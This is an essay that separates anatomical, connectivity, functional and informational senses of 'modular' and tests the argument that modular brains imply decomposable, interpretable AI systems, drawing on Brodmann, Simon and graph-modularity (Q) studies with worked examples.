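# Four senses of "modular" in arguments from brains to AI systems

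## The argument from modular brains to decomposable AI

In the loosest sense, a system is modular if its parts are in some way separate. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have called the brain modular for decades, and people who work on artificial intelligence sometimes cite this as a reason to expect that AI systems will also be divisible into parts that researchers could study, change or remove one at a time. But "modular" has at least four senses in the writing on brains, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. It can mean that the parts are in different places, that few connections run between them, that one can fail while the others keep working, or that one cannot access information held in the others.

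A compact example of the argument comes from a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take up a research question in AI safety. The team, mentored by John Wentworth, spent part of 2022 asking why some systems become modular and others don't. CallumMcDougall (2022) collected the team's posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in *Selection Theorems*; the other two authors are Avery and Lucius Bushnaq. Their project introduction contrasts evolution in nature, which gave humans a separate heart and liver, with simulated evolution on a computer, which tends to produce neural networks in which everything connects to everything. The team writes that humans have "distinct, modular sections of their brains that seem to do different things", and that the neurons and cells in each part of a human being interact and interconnect more with each other than with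 the other parts.

Those two sentences contain three claims. The first is that the brain has distinct sections, which is about location, and an anatomist could check it with a good map. The second is that the sections seem to do different things, which is about function. Checking it requires observing the brain during several tasks or finding out what goes wrong after damage. The third is that parts interconnect more within than between, which is about wiring, and even a perfect map of the brain's regions wouldn't show that. Checking it requires a list of connections and some idea of how many would fall inside each part by chance.

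The team measure only the wiring. They use Q, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance, "for lack of a better one", and they openly doubt how well it fits neural networks. Other writers on artificial networks also define "modular" by wiring. In the forum post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a network is modular when it splits easily into groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weaker ones to neurons outside. The team themselves study possible causes of such groups, such as tasks that change while keeping the same subtasks, or a penalty on connections.

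### An exchange in the comments

The team also published a companion post reviewing biological theories about the origin of modularity, where a reader objected that they were not distinguishing specialization from modularity. He wrote that specialization is about function and modularity is about connectivity. In his view, organs are an example of specialization and are "modular" only for logistical reasons. Digestive cells sit together so that food can reach them all, and muscle cells line up so that their forces add. He asked the team to imagine a body with teleportation, where heart cells and digestive cells could be scattered at random, with a direct link from the lungs to every cell. Each cell would still have its special job, but a diagram of the connections would no longer look very modular.

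Bushnaq, speaking for himself, replied that he saw the two as closely connected but not synonymous. He said the team wanted to explain exactly why it works better to have one cluster of cells that pumps and another that digests. He granted that the local character of physics is one reason, but said it can't be the only one, because designs on a computer, where distance doesn't matter, sometimes turn out modular too. He added that the team had not compared the modularity of current machine learning with that of the human brain. They had Q values for some image-recognition networks, and he asked whether the commenter knew of any paper that calculated Q for the brain.

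The commenter did not. He said he had assumed the authors meant gross anatomy, in which the cerebellum and the cortex are in different places, look different and do different things. He had just insisted that modularity is about connectivity, but when the discussion turned to brains he had been thinking about anatomy. Bushnaq answered that he was too.

The commenter then split the question about organs into why each cell doesn't both pump blood and digest food, and why the two kinds of cell aren't mixed together. He suspected that specialization explains the first and logistics the second. He supported the first answer by pointing out that a cell has only one membrane potential at a time, so if two jobs need different values, a single cell will do at least one of them badly. Bushnaq was not convinced, since a cell with both jobs might have evolved some other way of signalling. He said he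 was asking both questions, and suspected that the reasons were similar enough for "a set of general modularity theorems" to predict both phenomena. If a conjecture like this were true of all the senses of "modular", they would tend to occur together, so sliding from one to another would do little harm.

### Why the conclusion matters for AI safety

The team had a practical reason to care about modularity, which they thought might make interpretability much easier. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its insides. Their example is a network that classifies images as cats or dogs. A person would explain the task in terms of face shape, whiskers and mouth. If the network had a separate part for each of these, a researcher could explain it in much the same way. The team leaves open whether the modules in real networks match human concepts at all.

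They also had a more ambitious hope about goals. They write that humans seem to keep their goals somewhat separate from their picture of the world and from their strategies, and ask whether goals inside artificial agents are often submodules too. If not, they want to know whether training could be arranged so that goals end up in a submodule, where people could more easily modify and control them. Developers who found a system's goal in one identifiable part could inspect it and replace it if it was the wrong goal. If the goal were spread through the whole network, trying to change it might also change what the system knows and how it plans.

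In another forum discussion, one author gave the brain an even larger role in the inference. He or she said that beliefs about brains should be the main reference for beliefs about neural networks, and that we should update from there, as a forecaster does from a base rate. A critic thought this was close to a tautology, because one could equally claim that we will understand neural networks the way we understand houses, except where we have reasons to think otherwise.

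### What an artificial network consists of

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from one kind of small step. A *unit*, the counterpart of a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero. With this function, if a unit receives the inputs 3 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the output is 0. If the second weight were −0.5, the output would be 0.5. A weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

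Units are arranged in *layers*, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them. Large language models have billions of weights and other components too, but they still consist mostly of units, weights and layers.

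In *training*, engineers usually start from random weights, run examples through the network, compute an error score called the loss, and let a program shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many times. In simulated evolution, a program makes copies of a network with random changes and keeps the copies that score best. With either method, the score normally depends only on the network's answers, so a tidy internal arrangement doesn't itself improve the score unless somebody adds a term for it.

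A unit's location also makes no difference to the calculation. The commenter said that neural nets on a computer have teleportation, to some extent, because in a fully connected layer there is no penalty for linking each unit to every unit upstream. But he doubted that machine learning systems are always less modular than brains. An engineer can build a system with one network that chooses actions, another that estimates how well things are going and a third that predicts what will happen next, plus hand-written code for the reward. A person designed those divisions, whereas the argument from brains is mostly about divisions that might form inside a network during training.

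### Decomposability

The argument is meant to establish decomposability in AI systems. A system is *decomposable* if someone can understand, change or remove its parts one at a time, and can predict the behaviour of the whole from them. The classic treatment is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly but not negligibly. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

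Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts uneven, it soon evens out among the cubicles within a room, while differences between rooms take much longer to fade.

A small version makes both properties exact. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The cubicles within a room exchange heat at a rate *k*, and each cubicle exchanges heat with each cubicle in the other room at a much smaller rate ε. Write *T*₁ and *T*₂ for the temperatures of the cubicles in room A, and *A* and *B* for the average temperatures of the two rooms. Then

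$$\frac{d}{dt}(T_1-T_2)=-2(k+\varepsilon)(T_1-T_2)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}(A-B)=-4\varepsilon(A-B)$$

With *k* = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap inside a room shrinks at a rate of 2.02 and the gap between rooms at a rate of 0.04, about fifty times more slowly. The second equation contains only the averages, so one can forecast the average temperature of room A from the average of room B without knowing how room B's heat is spread over its cubicles.

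Decomposability has three uses here, and the building illustrates some better than others. It works well for *understanding the parts*, since for a while an observer can study one room as if the other did not exist. It also works for *predicting the whole from the parts*, because over longer periods two averages can replace four temperatures. *Changing or removing a part* is less straightforward. If the outer walls leak a little heat and the only radiator, in room A, is removed, room B stays warm at first because the link between the rooms is weak, but eventually the whole building gets cold.

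In systems other than Simon's building, one of the three uses can easily be possible without another. A mechanic can know exactly what a fuel pump does and still be unable to drive a car without one. Surgeons safely removed appendixes for generations with little idea what an appendix was for. And someone who knew the habits of every driver in a city might still be very bad at predicting its traffic jams.

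For an AI system, the uses correspond to different jobs. A researcher who wants to know what a group of units computes needs to understand a part. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill or replace one goal with another needs to change a part without damaging the rest. Anyone who has to vouch for the system in untested situations needs to predict the whole. The hope that a goal will have its own submodule involves both changing a part and predicting the whole, because a developer who edits the goal will also want to know what the edited system will do.

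### Four senses of "modular"

Writers on the brain distinguish kinds of modularity in different ways. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, separate modularity of structure from modularity of function, and note that recent evidence has led some researchers to question the extent of both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor named nine marks of a mental module in 1983, including restricted access to information, a fixed neural architecture and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A system is modular in his sense if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree, so two modular systems can have quite different sets of marks.

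Four senses matter for the argument about AI, and an ordinary company can illustrate them all.

- *Anatomical modularity*: the parts of a system occupy distinct, compact regions of space, as when each team has its own corridor of offices.
- *Connectivity modularity*: the units fall into groups with more connections inside them than chance would give, as when the phone records show clusters of people who mostly ring each other.
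- *Functional dissociability*: damage can impair one process with little or no effect on others, as when the payroll department is off sick and wages are late but the rest of the business runs normally.
- *Informational encapsulation*: while processing its input, a component cannot use information held elsewhere in the system, as when auditors must work from the papers in front of them and have no access to the sales team's confidential files.

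These can divide the same staff in four different ways. If the company abolishes fixed desks, the corridors no longer divide the staff, yet the phone records may look the same. The clusters in those records may follow projects and so cut across every department, with a lawyer, a designer and an engineer phoning each other all day. Payroll and billing might sit on different floors and never talk, yet both stop when the one accountant who signs off their work falls ill. An auditor can share an office with the sales team and phone them every morning without having a key to their filing cabinet.

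The Safety Camp claim that sections of the brain seem to do different things supports only *functional specialization*, which means that a part contributes more to one task than to others. Job titles are similarly limited evidence. A clerk who handles most of the invoices is specialized in invoices, but she may also be the only person who can restart the phone system, in which case her absence will affect every department. The Safety Camp claim doesn't establish whether one of those brain sections could fail alone or what information it can draw on while it works.

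## Spatially clustered brain regions

Anatomical modularity concerns where a system's parts are, but testing for it requires identifying those parts by something other than their location. Any brain can be divided into compact regions, whether or not it is modular. Anatomists therefore sort brain cells by another property, such as their shape or the stimuli they respond to, and then check whether cells of the same type lie together.

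A student can find the cerebellum with the naked eye, because it sits under the back of the brain and has much finer folds than the rest. Regions within the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that covers the two hemispheres, are harder to tell apart, because without a microscope one stretch of cortex looks much like another.

The best-known map of the cortex comes from Korbinian Brodmann, a German neurologist who published it in a 1909 book that Laurence Garey later translated as *Brodmann's Localisation in the Cerebral Cortex*. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells. Brodmann studied stained slices and drew borders where the density, size or type of the cells changed, or where a layer split in two or disappeared. He then numbered each area. In 1903 he had already described a sharp border between two neighbouring folds near the top of the brain that have totally different cell structures.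 Neurologists still use his numbers, such as area 4 for the motor cortex and area 17 for the first visual area.

Sharp borders like this are good evidence that the cortex has distinct regions, but they don't settle how many. *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* lists early maps by Alfred Campbell, with 14 areas, Elliot Smith, with 50, and Brodmann, with 52. *Pioneers of modern brain research* gives 43 for Brodmann's map, whose numbering has gaps because he used some numbers only for other animals, and reports that newer work divides the cortex into about 200 areas. It adds that some of Brodmann's areas, such as area 19 in the visual cortex, are not functionally meaningful units, and that people's brains differ enough that any map needs to account for the variation.

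Area 17 provides another sort of evidence because it contains a map of the visual field. Simply Psychology's *Brodmann Areas Of The Brain* explains that every point a person sees corresponds to a specific spot in the cortex. Neighboring points in view mostly correspond to neighboring spots in area 17, so cells with related functions lie close together. But the map has few natural boundaries, because the point a cell responds to shifts gradually from one cell to the next. Spatial order alone therefore doesn't divide the cells into separate parts.

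### What Brodmann thought about function

Garey writes in his introduction that few people have seen Brodmann's 1909 book and even fewer have read it, which may be why Brodmann is known for a simpler view than he held. In his last chapter, Brodmann distinguishes "total or collective functions" from "localised functions", and absolute from relative localisation. Relying on Karl Zilles's historical article *Brodmann* (2018), Béna and Goodman report that he thought only very elementary functions could be completely localised, and that complex functions came from many areas interacting.

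According to *Intracranial recording*, Brodmann believed that each area should serve a specific function. The two accounts are compatible if he meant an elementary function rather than something like memory or planning.

### Three claims about a region

"Face recognition is in the fusiform gyrus" (a fold on the underside of the brain) could mean that this piece of cortex has distinct tissue, that face recognition runs there, or that this piece of cortex recognises faces and does nothing else. People often treat these as one claim, although each needs its own evidence.

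Researchers can check the claim about tissue with a microscope, without knowing what the cells do. To show that a function runs in a region, they usually record activity or study damage. Functional MRI, the most common way to record activity in people, measures changes in blood flow, and a region might be active during a task without being important to it. Béna and Goodman repeat Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's comparison that an image of a car's speedometer would show how fast the car is going but not what moves it. Evidence from damage comes closer to showing cause and effect, though it has other problems.

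The claim that a region serves only one function is the hardest to support, because it requires ruling out every other function. A researcher who tests faces, houses and tools and finds a response only to faces has ruled out houses and tools, but not music, arithmetic or birds. A single well-established second function would refute the claim.

Area 19 shows that a region can have distinct tissue without matching a function. Conversely, a function could run in cells scattered across several of Brodmann's areas, or in half of one. A function can also share a region with other functions.

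### Strong and weak localization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has terms for the last two claims. A system is *strongly localized* if it runs in neural circuitry that is fairly limited in extent and serves only that system. It is *weakly localized* if it runs in distributed networks that overlap with those of other systems. The circuitry of a strongly localized system doesn't have to form one compact region. Four small, separate patches of cortex that together detect motion and do nothing else would qualify.

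Suppose a brain has three regions and three tasks, and each task uses its own region. All three tasks are then strongly localized. In a second brain, reading uses regions 1 and 2, drawing uses 2 and 3, and singing uses 1 and 3, so each region serves two tasks. An anatomist with a microscope could find the same borders between regions in both brains.

The Encyclopedia's candidates for strong localization are mostly perceptual, including colour vision in an area called V4, motion detection in an area called MT, and face recognition in part of the fusiform gyrus. But even the face area is also active when people perceive cars and birds. Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe once considered dedicated to producing speech, also plays a role in recognising other people's actions, putting actions in sequence and imagining movements. According to the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, cited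 in the Encyclopedia, most cortical regions of any size take part in different tasks across different domains. The entry concludes that imaging studies generally support weak localization at best. *The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia* similarly describes overlap at the borders between regions and several functions in areas that researchers once considered extremely specialized.

*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) describes a family of theories that would explain this. In these theories, evolution or normal development often puts a circuit to a new use, and the circuit often keeps its original function. The circuit may hardly have to change, since new functional connections can be enough. If these theories are right, reuse is a normal part of brain organisation, and a region should gain uses over time.

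The imaging evidence isn't conclusive, because one point in a typical functional MRI image covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two tasks that activate the same point could be using different cells. Finer measurements might show some strong localization that current images miss, but the dedicated circuits would be much smaller than the regions people usually have in mind when they call the brain modular. Some defenders of modularity don't make the strong claim, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind consists of modules. He drops strong localization from his definition because it would prevent modules from sharing parts.

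### Bergeron's two inferences

Another way to defend the face area is to describe its function differently. Perhaps it tells apart very similar members of a familiar category, and faces are the category in which nearly everyone is an expert. A bird-watcher would then use the same area to tell warblers apart. The philosopher Vincent Bergeron has made a general proposal of this kind.

In *Anatomical and Functional Modularity in Cognitive Science* (2007), Bergeron distinguishes two inferences that researchers make about modules. The *functional modularity inference* goes from behaviour to a component of the mind. If some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise tools, a researcher concludes that the mind has a component for recognising faces. The *anatomical modularity inference* goes from that component to a place in the brain. If the patients all have damage in the same area,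 the researcher concludes that the component is in that area.

The functional inference could be right even if the anatomical one is wrong. The mind might have a component for faces whose cells are widely scattered, and the damaged area might only carry signals between them. The damage would then disrupt the component without showing where its cells are. Neither inference shows that the area does nothing else.

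Bergeron then separates two senses of a region's "function". Its *cognitive role* is its part in a larger mental activity, such as producing speech. Its *cognitive working* is the kind of operation it carries out, whatever the subject matter. Broca's area has several roles on the evidence above, but it might still have a single working, perhaps something like putting items in the right order, since speech and action both require that.

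Bergeron develops the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive architecture and the brain* (2008). He assumes that high-level functions such as decision-making or face recognition arise from interactions between simpler operations that discrete brain regions carry out. He argues that to find those operations, researchers may need to describe them without mentioning faces, words or any other particular kind of input. He calls this the working zone approach. In *Carving the Mind at Its Homologous Joints* (2018), he wrote that evidence was mounting that many brain structures take part in tasks across different domains. If so, a structure's functional role would usually depend on the context.

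With this distinction, one can accept the evidence against strong localization and still think that each region does one thing. But this position is weaker than it may look, because "arranging items in order" is so broad that almost any new finding would fit it. If Broca's area were found to be active when people listen to music, a defender could reply that music has an order too. A description of a region's working is a real hypothesis only if it rules something out, for example by predicting that the region will be inactive while people judge colours.

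Even a correct description of how a region works would leave much of the question of decomposability unsettled. If a phone used one routine to sort both contacts and bank payments, a programmer could understand that routine completely without realizing that removing it would break the banking app. To predict that, she would also need to know everything that uses the routine.

### Why related cells lie together

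Brains benefit from keeping cells that exchange many signals close together, because the fibres that carry those signals, called axons, can then be shorter. Axons take up space that the brain could use for something else, and they take energy to build, maintain and operate. Signals also need time to travel along them. In thin fibres without insulation, signals move at roughly one metre per second, so they cross a millimetre in about a thousandth of a second and ten centimetres in about a tenth of a second. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more space.

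A row of eight cells shows the effect on layout. The cells sit one unit of length apart, at positions 1 to 8, and form two groups of four. Each cell connects to the other three in its own group and to none in the other group. If one group occupies positions 1 to 4 and the other 5 to 8, each group needs 10 units of wire, for a total of 20. If the groups alternate along the row, every distance within a group doubles and the total is 40. Q is the same for both rows because it depends only on the list of connections, which is the same in each. Only the first row is anatomically modular, and it needs half as much wire as the second.

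If every cell instead connects to every other cell, the total is 84 units of wire in any order, because the row always contains the same set of distances. Saving wire is therefore a reason to cluster cells in space only when the connections are already uneven. Rearranging the cells can't by itself explain why the connections form groups. Penalizing connections might also change which ones exist, and researchers have tested this in simulated evolution.

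Béna and Goodman cite several studies in which real brains come close to the minimum total length of wire, with parts in nearly the best positions for it. The same literature also describes exceptions that use extra wire: long-range connections, a "rich club" of neurons densely connected to each other, and some components that are not where they would need the least wire. The usual explanation is a trade-off, in which some long connections are worth the extra wire because they help the brain process information. Saving wire can thus explain much of the clustering without making every region self-contained.

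The extreme case is the forum commenter's imaginary body with effortless teleportation, which would need no organs in the usual sense. In a brain like that, connecting opposite ends of the head would take no more resources than connecting neighboring cells. The alternating row would be just as good as the clustered one, and an anatomist who found cells of one type grouped together would need another explanation, perhaps how the brain grows.

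### Position in an artificial network

Inside a fully connected layer, an artificial network is very close to the teleportation case, and a small example can show this exactly. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output. The first weight matrix has a row for each hidden unit, and the second has a column for each hidden unit:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&0.5\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

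With inputs 3 and 2, the hidden totals are 1, 2.5 and −1. Replacing negative totals with zero gives 1, 2.5 and 0, so the output is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2.5 + 5 × 0 = 12.

Now move the third hidden unit to the front, taking its row in the first matrix and its column in the second along with it:

$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}5&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden values are now 0, 1 and 2.5, and the output is 5 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 2.5, which is 12 again. Both matrices have to change together. With the new rows and the old columns, the output would be 16.5, because each hidden value would be multiplied by the wrong weight.

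The same holds for any number of hidden units and any input *x*. Write σ for the function that acts on each hidden unit separately, and *P* for a matrix that only changes the order of a list. Then

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

The first step works because reordering the totals before applying σ to each of them gives the same result as reordering them afterward. The second works because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. Three hidden units have 6 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, and for any given input, every order gives a network with the same output.

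So position within such a layer carries no information. If a researcher draws the units in a row and the ones that respond to cats are next to each other, this is an accident of numbering. She could produce the same pattern on purpose by sorting the units by what they respond to. The result would look like a brain map with a cat region and a dog region, but it wouldn't make the network any easier to take apart. Any groups of units with related functions exist before the sorting, and she has to find them from the units' weights or activity.

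Layers in an artificial network have a position of a kind, their depth, and swapping two layers usually changes the output. Depth is a place in a sequence of steps, whereas a region of cortex has a location in physical space. A researcher can say that a function runs in layer 10, but the claim that layer 10 does nothing else needs separate evidence, as it does for a brain region. Many image networks also contain convolutional layers, which engineers design so that the units form a grid matching the image and each unit takes its input from a small neighbourhood. Apart from being designed, this grid is a fairly close counterpart of the map in area 17.

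The transformer, the design behind most large language models, has *attention heads*, which separately calculate how strongly each word in a text should draw on other words. An engineer can swap two heads in the same layer, together with their weights, without changing the output. Moving a single unit from one head to another generally does change the output, because each head computes its own pattern of attention. A head therefore has a boundary but no meaningful location in its layer. Designers set that boundary, but training may spread one function over many heads or put several functions in one.

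The weights also have physical locations, in the memory of computer chips. Large models often run on many chips, and moving numbers between them takes time and energy, so something like the brain's wiring cost still exists. Engineers take this into account when they design a model and decide where to store it, but ordinary training doesn't, because it only lowers the loss, which doesn't depend on which chip holds which weights. Moving a block of weights to another chip leaves the output the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers who want distance to matter during training have to add it themselves, for instance by giving each unit an artificial position in space and penalising long connections.

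## Densely connected subnetworks

Researchers measure connectivity modularity by representing the system as a *graph*, a set of points called nodes with lines called edges between some of them. A node can stand for a neuron, an artificial unit or a whole region of the brain. In the simplest graphs an edge is either present or absent, and in a *weighted* graph each edge also has a strength.

The usual score is Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It is the share of edges that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall inside them by chance.

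### Calculating Q

Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with six nodes and seven edges. If each triangle counts as a group, six of the seven edges are inside groups. That share can't be the score by itself, because putting all the nodes in one group makes it 100% for any graph.

The chance baseline solves this problem. Imagine cutting each edge in the middle, which leaves 14 loose ends, and then joining the ends up again at random. Each node keeps its number of edges, called its *degree*, but its partners are now a matter of luck. The nodes in one triangle have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so they hold 7 of the 14 ends. A random end therefore belongs to that triangle half the time, and both ends of a random edge belong to it about a quarter of the time. The real share is 3/7. The other triangle gives the same numbers, so

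$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7}-\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{5}{14}\approx 0.36$$

For a graph with *L* edges, write *l*ₛ for the number of edges inside group *s* and *d*ₛ for the sum of the degrees of its nodes. Then

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The squared term slightly overstates the fraction expected by chance, because an end can't join itself. In the example, the exact figure is 7/14 × 6/13, or about 0.23 instead of 0.25, but the difference becomes negligible in large graphs.

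Other ways of dividing the six nodes score lower. Putting them all in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0, moving one end of the bridge into the opposite triangle's group gives 0.12, and putting each node in its own group gives −0.17. Researchers usually take a Q above 0.3 as a sign of modular organisation, according to *ADHD symptoms are associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*, and the division into two triangles scores just above that.

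But a graph can have a high Q without having distinct groups. Suppose 100 nodes form a circle, and each connects only to its two neighbours. The circle has no natural place to cut. Yet if it is cut into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 edges are inside arcs, compared with 10 expected by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The score is high because every edge is short, whereas the baseline allows a node to connect to any other node, however far away.

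Brains also favour short connections, which use less wiring, and this could account for some of their modularity. Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, changed the standard method of finding modules to focus on connections that a rule for saving wiring would not predict. The modules they found differed from those the standard method finds. This suggests that the standard modules partly reflect which regions are close together, so that a measure of connectivity includes some anatomical information.

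### Searching for the best groups

Q scores one division of a network into groups. To score the network itself, researchers look for the division with the highest Q. There are only 203 ways to divide six nodes into groups, so a computer can try them all. With 90 nodes, there are about 6 × 10²⁶ ways to form just two groups, too many for any computer to check.

Programs therefore take shortcuts. *Effects of Brain Parcellation on the Characterization of Topological Deterioration in Alzheimer's* describes the popular Louvain algorithm, which first looks for small modules that improve Q locally. It then treats each module as a single node in a new, smaller network and repeats the process until Q stops rising. A shortcut like this can stop at a division that no small change improves, even though a very different division would score higher.

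The grouping with the highest Q may not be the right one, either. If ten triangles are joined in a ring, with one edge from each triangle to the next, anyone looking at a drawing of the network would see ten groups. Each triangle has three edges inside it and there are 40 edges in all, so the ten groups score 10 × (3/40 − 1/100) = 0.65. Merging neighbouring triangles into five pairs puts seven edges inside each pair and raises the score to 5 × (7/40 − 1/25) = 0.675, so a program that maximises Q will pick the pairs over the single triangles.

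With *n* triangles in the ring, separate triangles score 3/4 − 1/*n* and pairs score 7/8 − 2/*n*, so pairs win whenever there are more than eight triangles. The triangles are the same in a ring of six as in a ring of ten, but the number of edges expected by chance between two neighbouring triangles is 8/*n*, which falls as the ring grows. Once this number drops below one, even a single edge between them is more than expected. Network scientists use the term *resolution limit* for this effect, in which maximising Q in a large enough network can merge small groups that are clearly distinct.

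A common remedy is to multiply the chance term by a number γ, the resolution parameter. As *The R1-weighted connectome* explains, values below 1 produce larger modules and values above 1 tend to produce smaller ones. With γ = 1.5, the ten triangles score higher (0.6) than the five pairs (0.575). This remedy requires choosing γ, and the same study did so by trying every value from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.1, running the Louvain algorithm 1,000 times at each one, and using a measure of agreement between divisions to pick among them.

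Many divisions can also score almost equally well. The ten triangles can form pairs in two ways, depending on where one starts, and both score 0.675. Another 25 divisions merge only four pairs and leave two triangles alone, and they score 0.67. These divisions group the triangles differently, but their Q scores give little or no reason to choose between them. In a brain network, a region near the border of two modules might switch modules from one run of the program to the next. *The dynamics of functional brain network segregation in feedback-driven learning* ran the search 500 times and then worked out a consensus. This makes the result more stable, but a region that sits between two modules is still assigned to one of them.

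### Structural and functional graphs of the brain

Neuroscientists look for modules in two kinds of brain graph. In a graph of *structural connectivity*, the edges are tracts, the bundles of fibres that run between regions. Researchers can estimate these in a living person with a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water, which moves more easily along fibres than across them. A program then traces likely routes, called streamlines. *Dynamic reconfiguration of macaque brain networks during natural vision*, for instance, divided the monkey brain into 184 regions and connected two regions if more than ten streamlines ran between them.

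In a graph of *functional connectivity*, an edge between two regions means that their activity tends to rise and fall together, whether or not any fibres run between them. Two regions driven by a third could be strongly correlated without exchanging any signals. Despite its name, the measure doesn't identify physical connections or the regions' functions.

He, Wang and colleagues (2009) provide a clear example of a functional Q in *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans*. They used functional MRI to record people at rest and divided the brain into 90 regions. They kept an edge only where the correlation between two regions passed a strict statistical test across the whole group, which left about 337 of the 4,005 possible edges (8.41%). They then searched for the best division into modules with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts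 a worse division to avoid getting stuck. They found five modules, with a Q of 0.66.

The algorithm was given no information about what the regions do, but the modules it found resemble known brain systems. One contains all 14 regions of the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, which mainly process vision. Another combines areas for movement, touch and hearing. A third consists mostly of frontal and parietal regions involved in attention, and a fourth resembles the "default" network described in earlier studies. The last contains the hippocampus, the thalamus and other deep structures. This is good evidence that the modules aren't an accident of the algorithm, but weaker evidence about what each one does, because He and colleagues interpreted them using earlier research on the regions.

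In the forum exchange about organs, Bushnaq asked whether anyone knew of a paper that calculated Q for the brain. A paper by He et al. had done so 13 years earlier, but it would have answered a slightly different question, because the edges in its network are correlations and Bushnaq was interested in wiring.

For a structural graph, *Structural network alterations in patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma after radiotherapy* gives a Q of 0.39, again using the Louvain algorithm and keeping 10% of the possible edges. The patients had received radiation to the head, so this is not a figure for healthy brains. The number of modules also changed with the share of edges the researchers kept. In another structural study, in 2008, Patric Hagmann and colleagues divided the cortex into 998 small regions in five people and found six modules, each made of neighbouring regions.

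The values 0.66 and 0.39 don't show that the brain's activity is more modular than its wiring. *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* reports an average Q of only 0.37 for functional connectivity at rest, which He and colleagues also measured. Its graphs describe individuals instead of a group, have thousands of nodes instead of 90, and use different cut-offs for what counts as an edge. Any of these differences might explain the gap. The human brain has no single Q, and comparing it with an artificial network would mean little unless someone built both graphs in the same way.

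The two kinds of graph also change at very different speeds. Major tracts stay much the same from one minute to the next, while correlations can change as soon as a person starts a new task. *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* calculates Q from correlations between 200 regions and calls it "a measure of the decomposability of brain connectivity into distinct modules". That is a fair description of Q, but it refers to decomposing a graph. Q doesn't show whether anyone could remove one of those sets of regions and predict what the rest of the brain would do.

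### Modules within modules

When He and colleagues ran their search again inside individual modules, they found smaller ones. The module for movement, touch and hearing split into two, with hearing on its own, and the default network split into three. These inner divisions were less sharp, with Q at 0.20 in the first module and 0.42 in the default network.

David Meunier, Renaud Lambiotte and Edward Bullmore (2010) call this *hierarchical modularity*, where roughly the same grouping appears at several scales. Simon's building has it too, with cubicles inside rooms. The resolution parameter then roughly sets the scale at which groups are found, and there needn't be one correct setting, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the building really consists of rooms or of cubicles.

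Asking how many modules the brain has is therefore of little use without specifying a scale. Scale also matters for the argument about AI, because someone who hopes to edit a system's goals needs the groups to be separate at the scale of goals. A network could have clear groups at a much larger or smaller scale and none at that one.

### The proposal to define modules by connections

Some philosophers have welcomed Q as a way out of the argument over mental modules. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* (Colombo, 2013) argues that the debate has stalled because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether something is a module. Fodor's marks come in degrees, and he never specified how much restriction on information is enough. Later authors mostly defined a module by functional specialization, and many tried to identify specializations by asking which problems the mind evolved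 to solve. Colombo thinks this leaves them too free to propose a module for any task they can imagine our ancestors facing.

He suggests starting from the network instead. Researchers define the nodes and edges, run an algorithm, and get a set of modules and a score. The method is explicit, uses data about brains, and doesn't depend on an account of evolution. He separates the question of how modular the brain is from how many adaptations it contains and how differentiated its functions are. To show that modularity can increase without the other two, he borrows two hypotheses from the psychologist Clark Barrett. In the first, brains grew because more processing power was useful, and they might have become more modular as a side effect of size, with no new specializations. In the second, they grew because specialized regions were useful, so greater modularity would indicate greater specialization.

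Colombo is right that Q is more precise than Fodor's list, but some vagueness remains in the choices researchers make before calculating it. They have to decide what counts as a node, how strong an edge must be and which scale to examine, and these decisions can plausibly change Q from 0.37 to 0.66. Colombo accepts that such choices affect the results, but replies that they aren't arbitrary, since they depend on the research question, and that different methods mostly agree.

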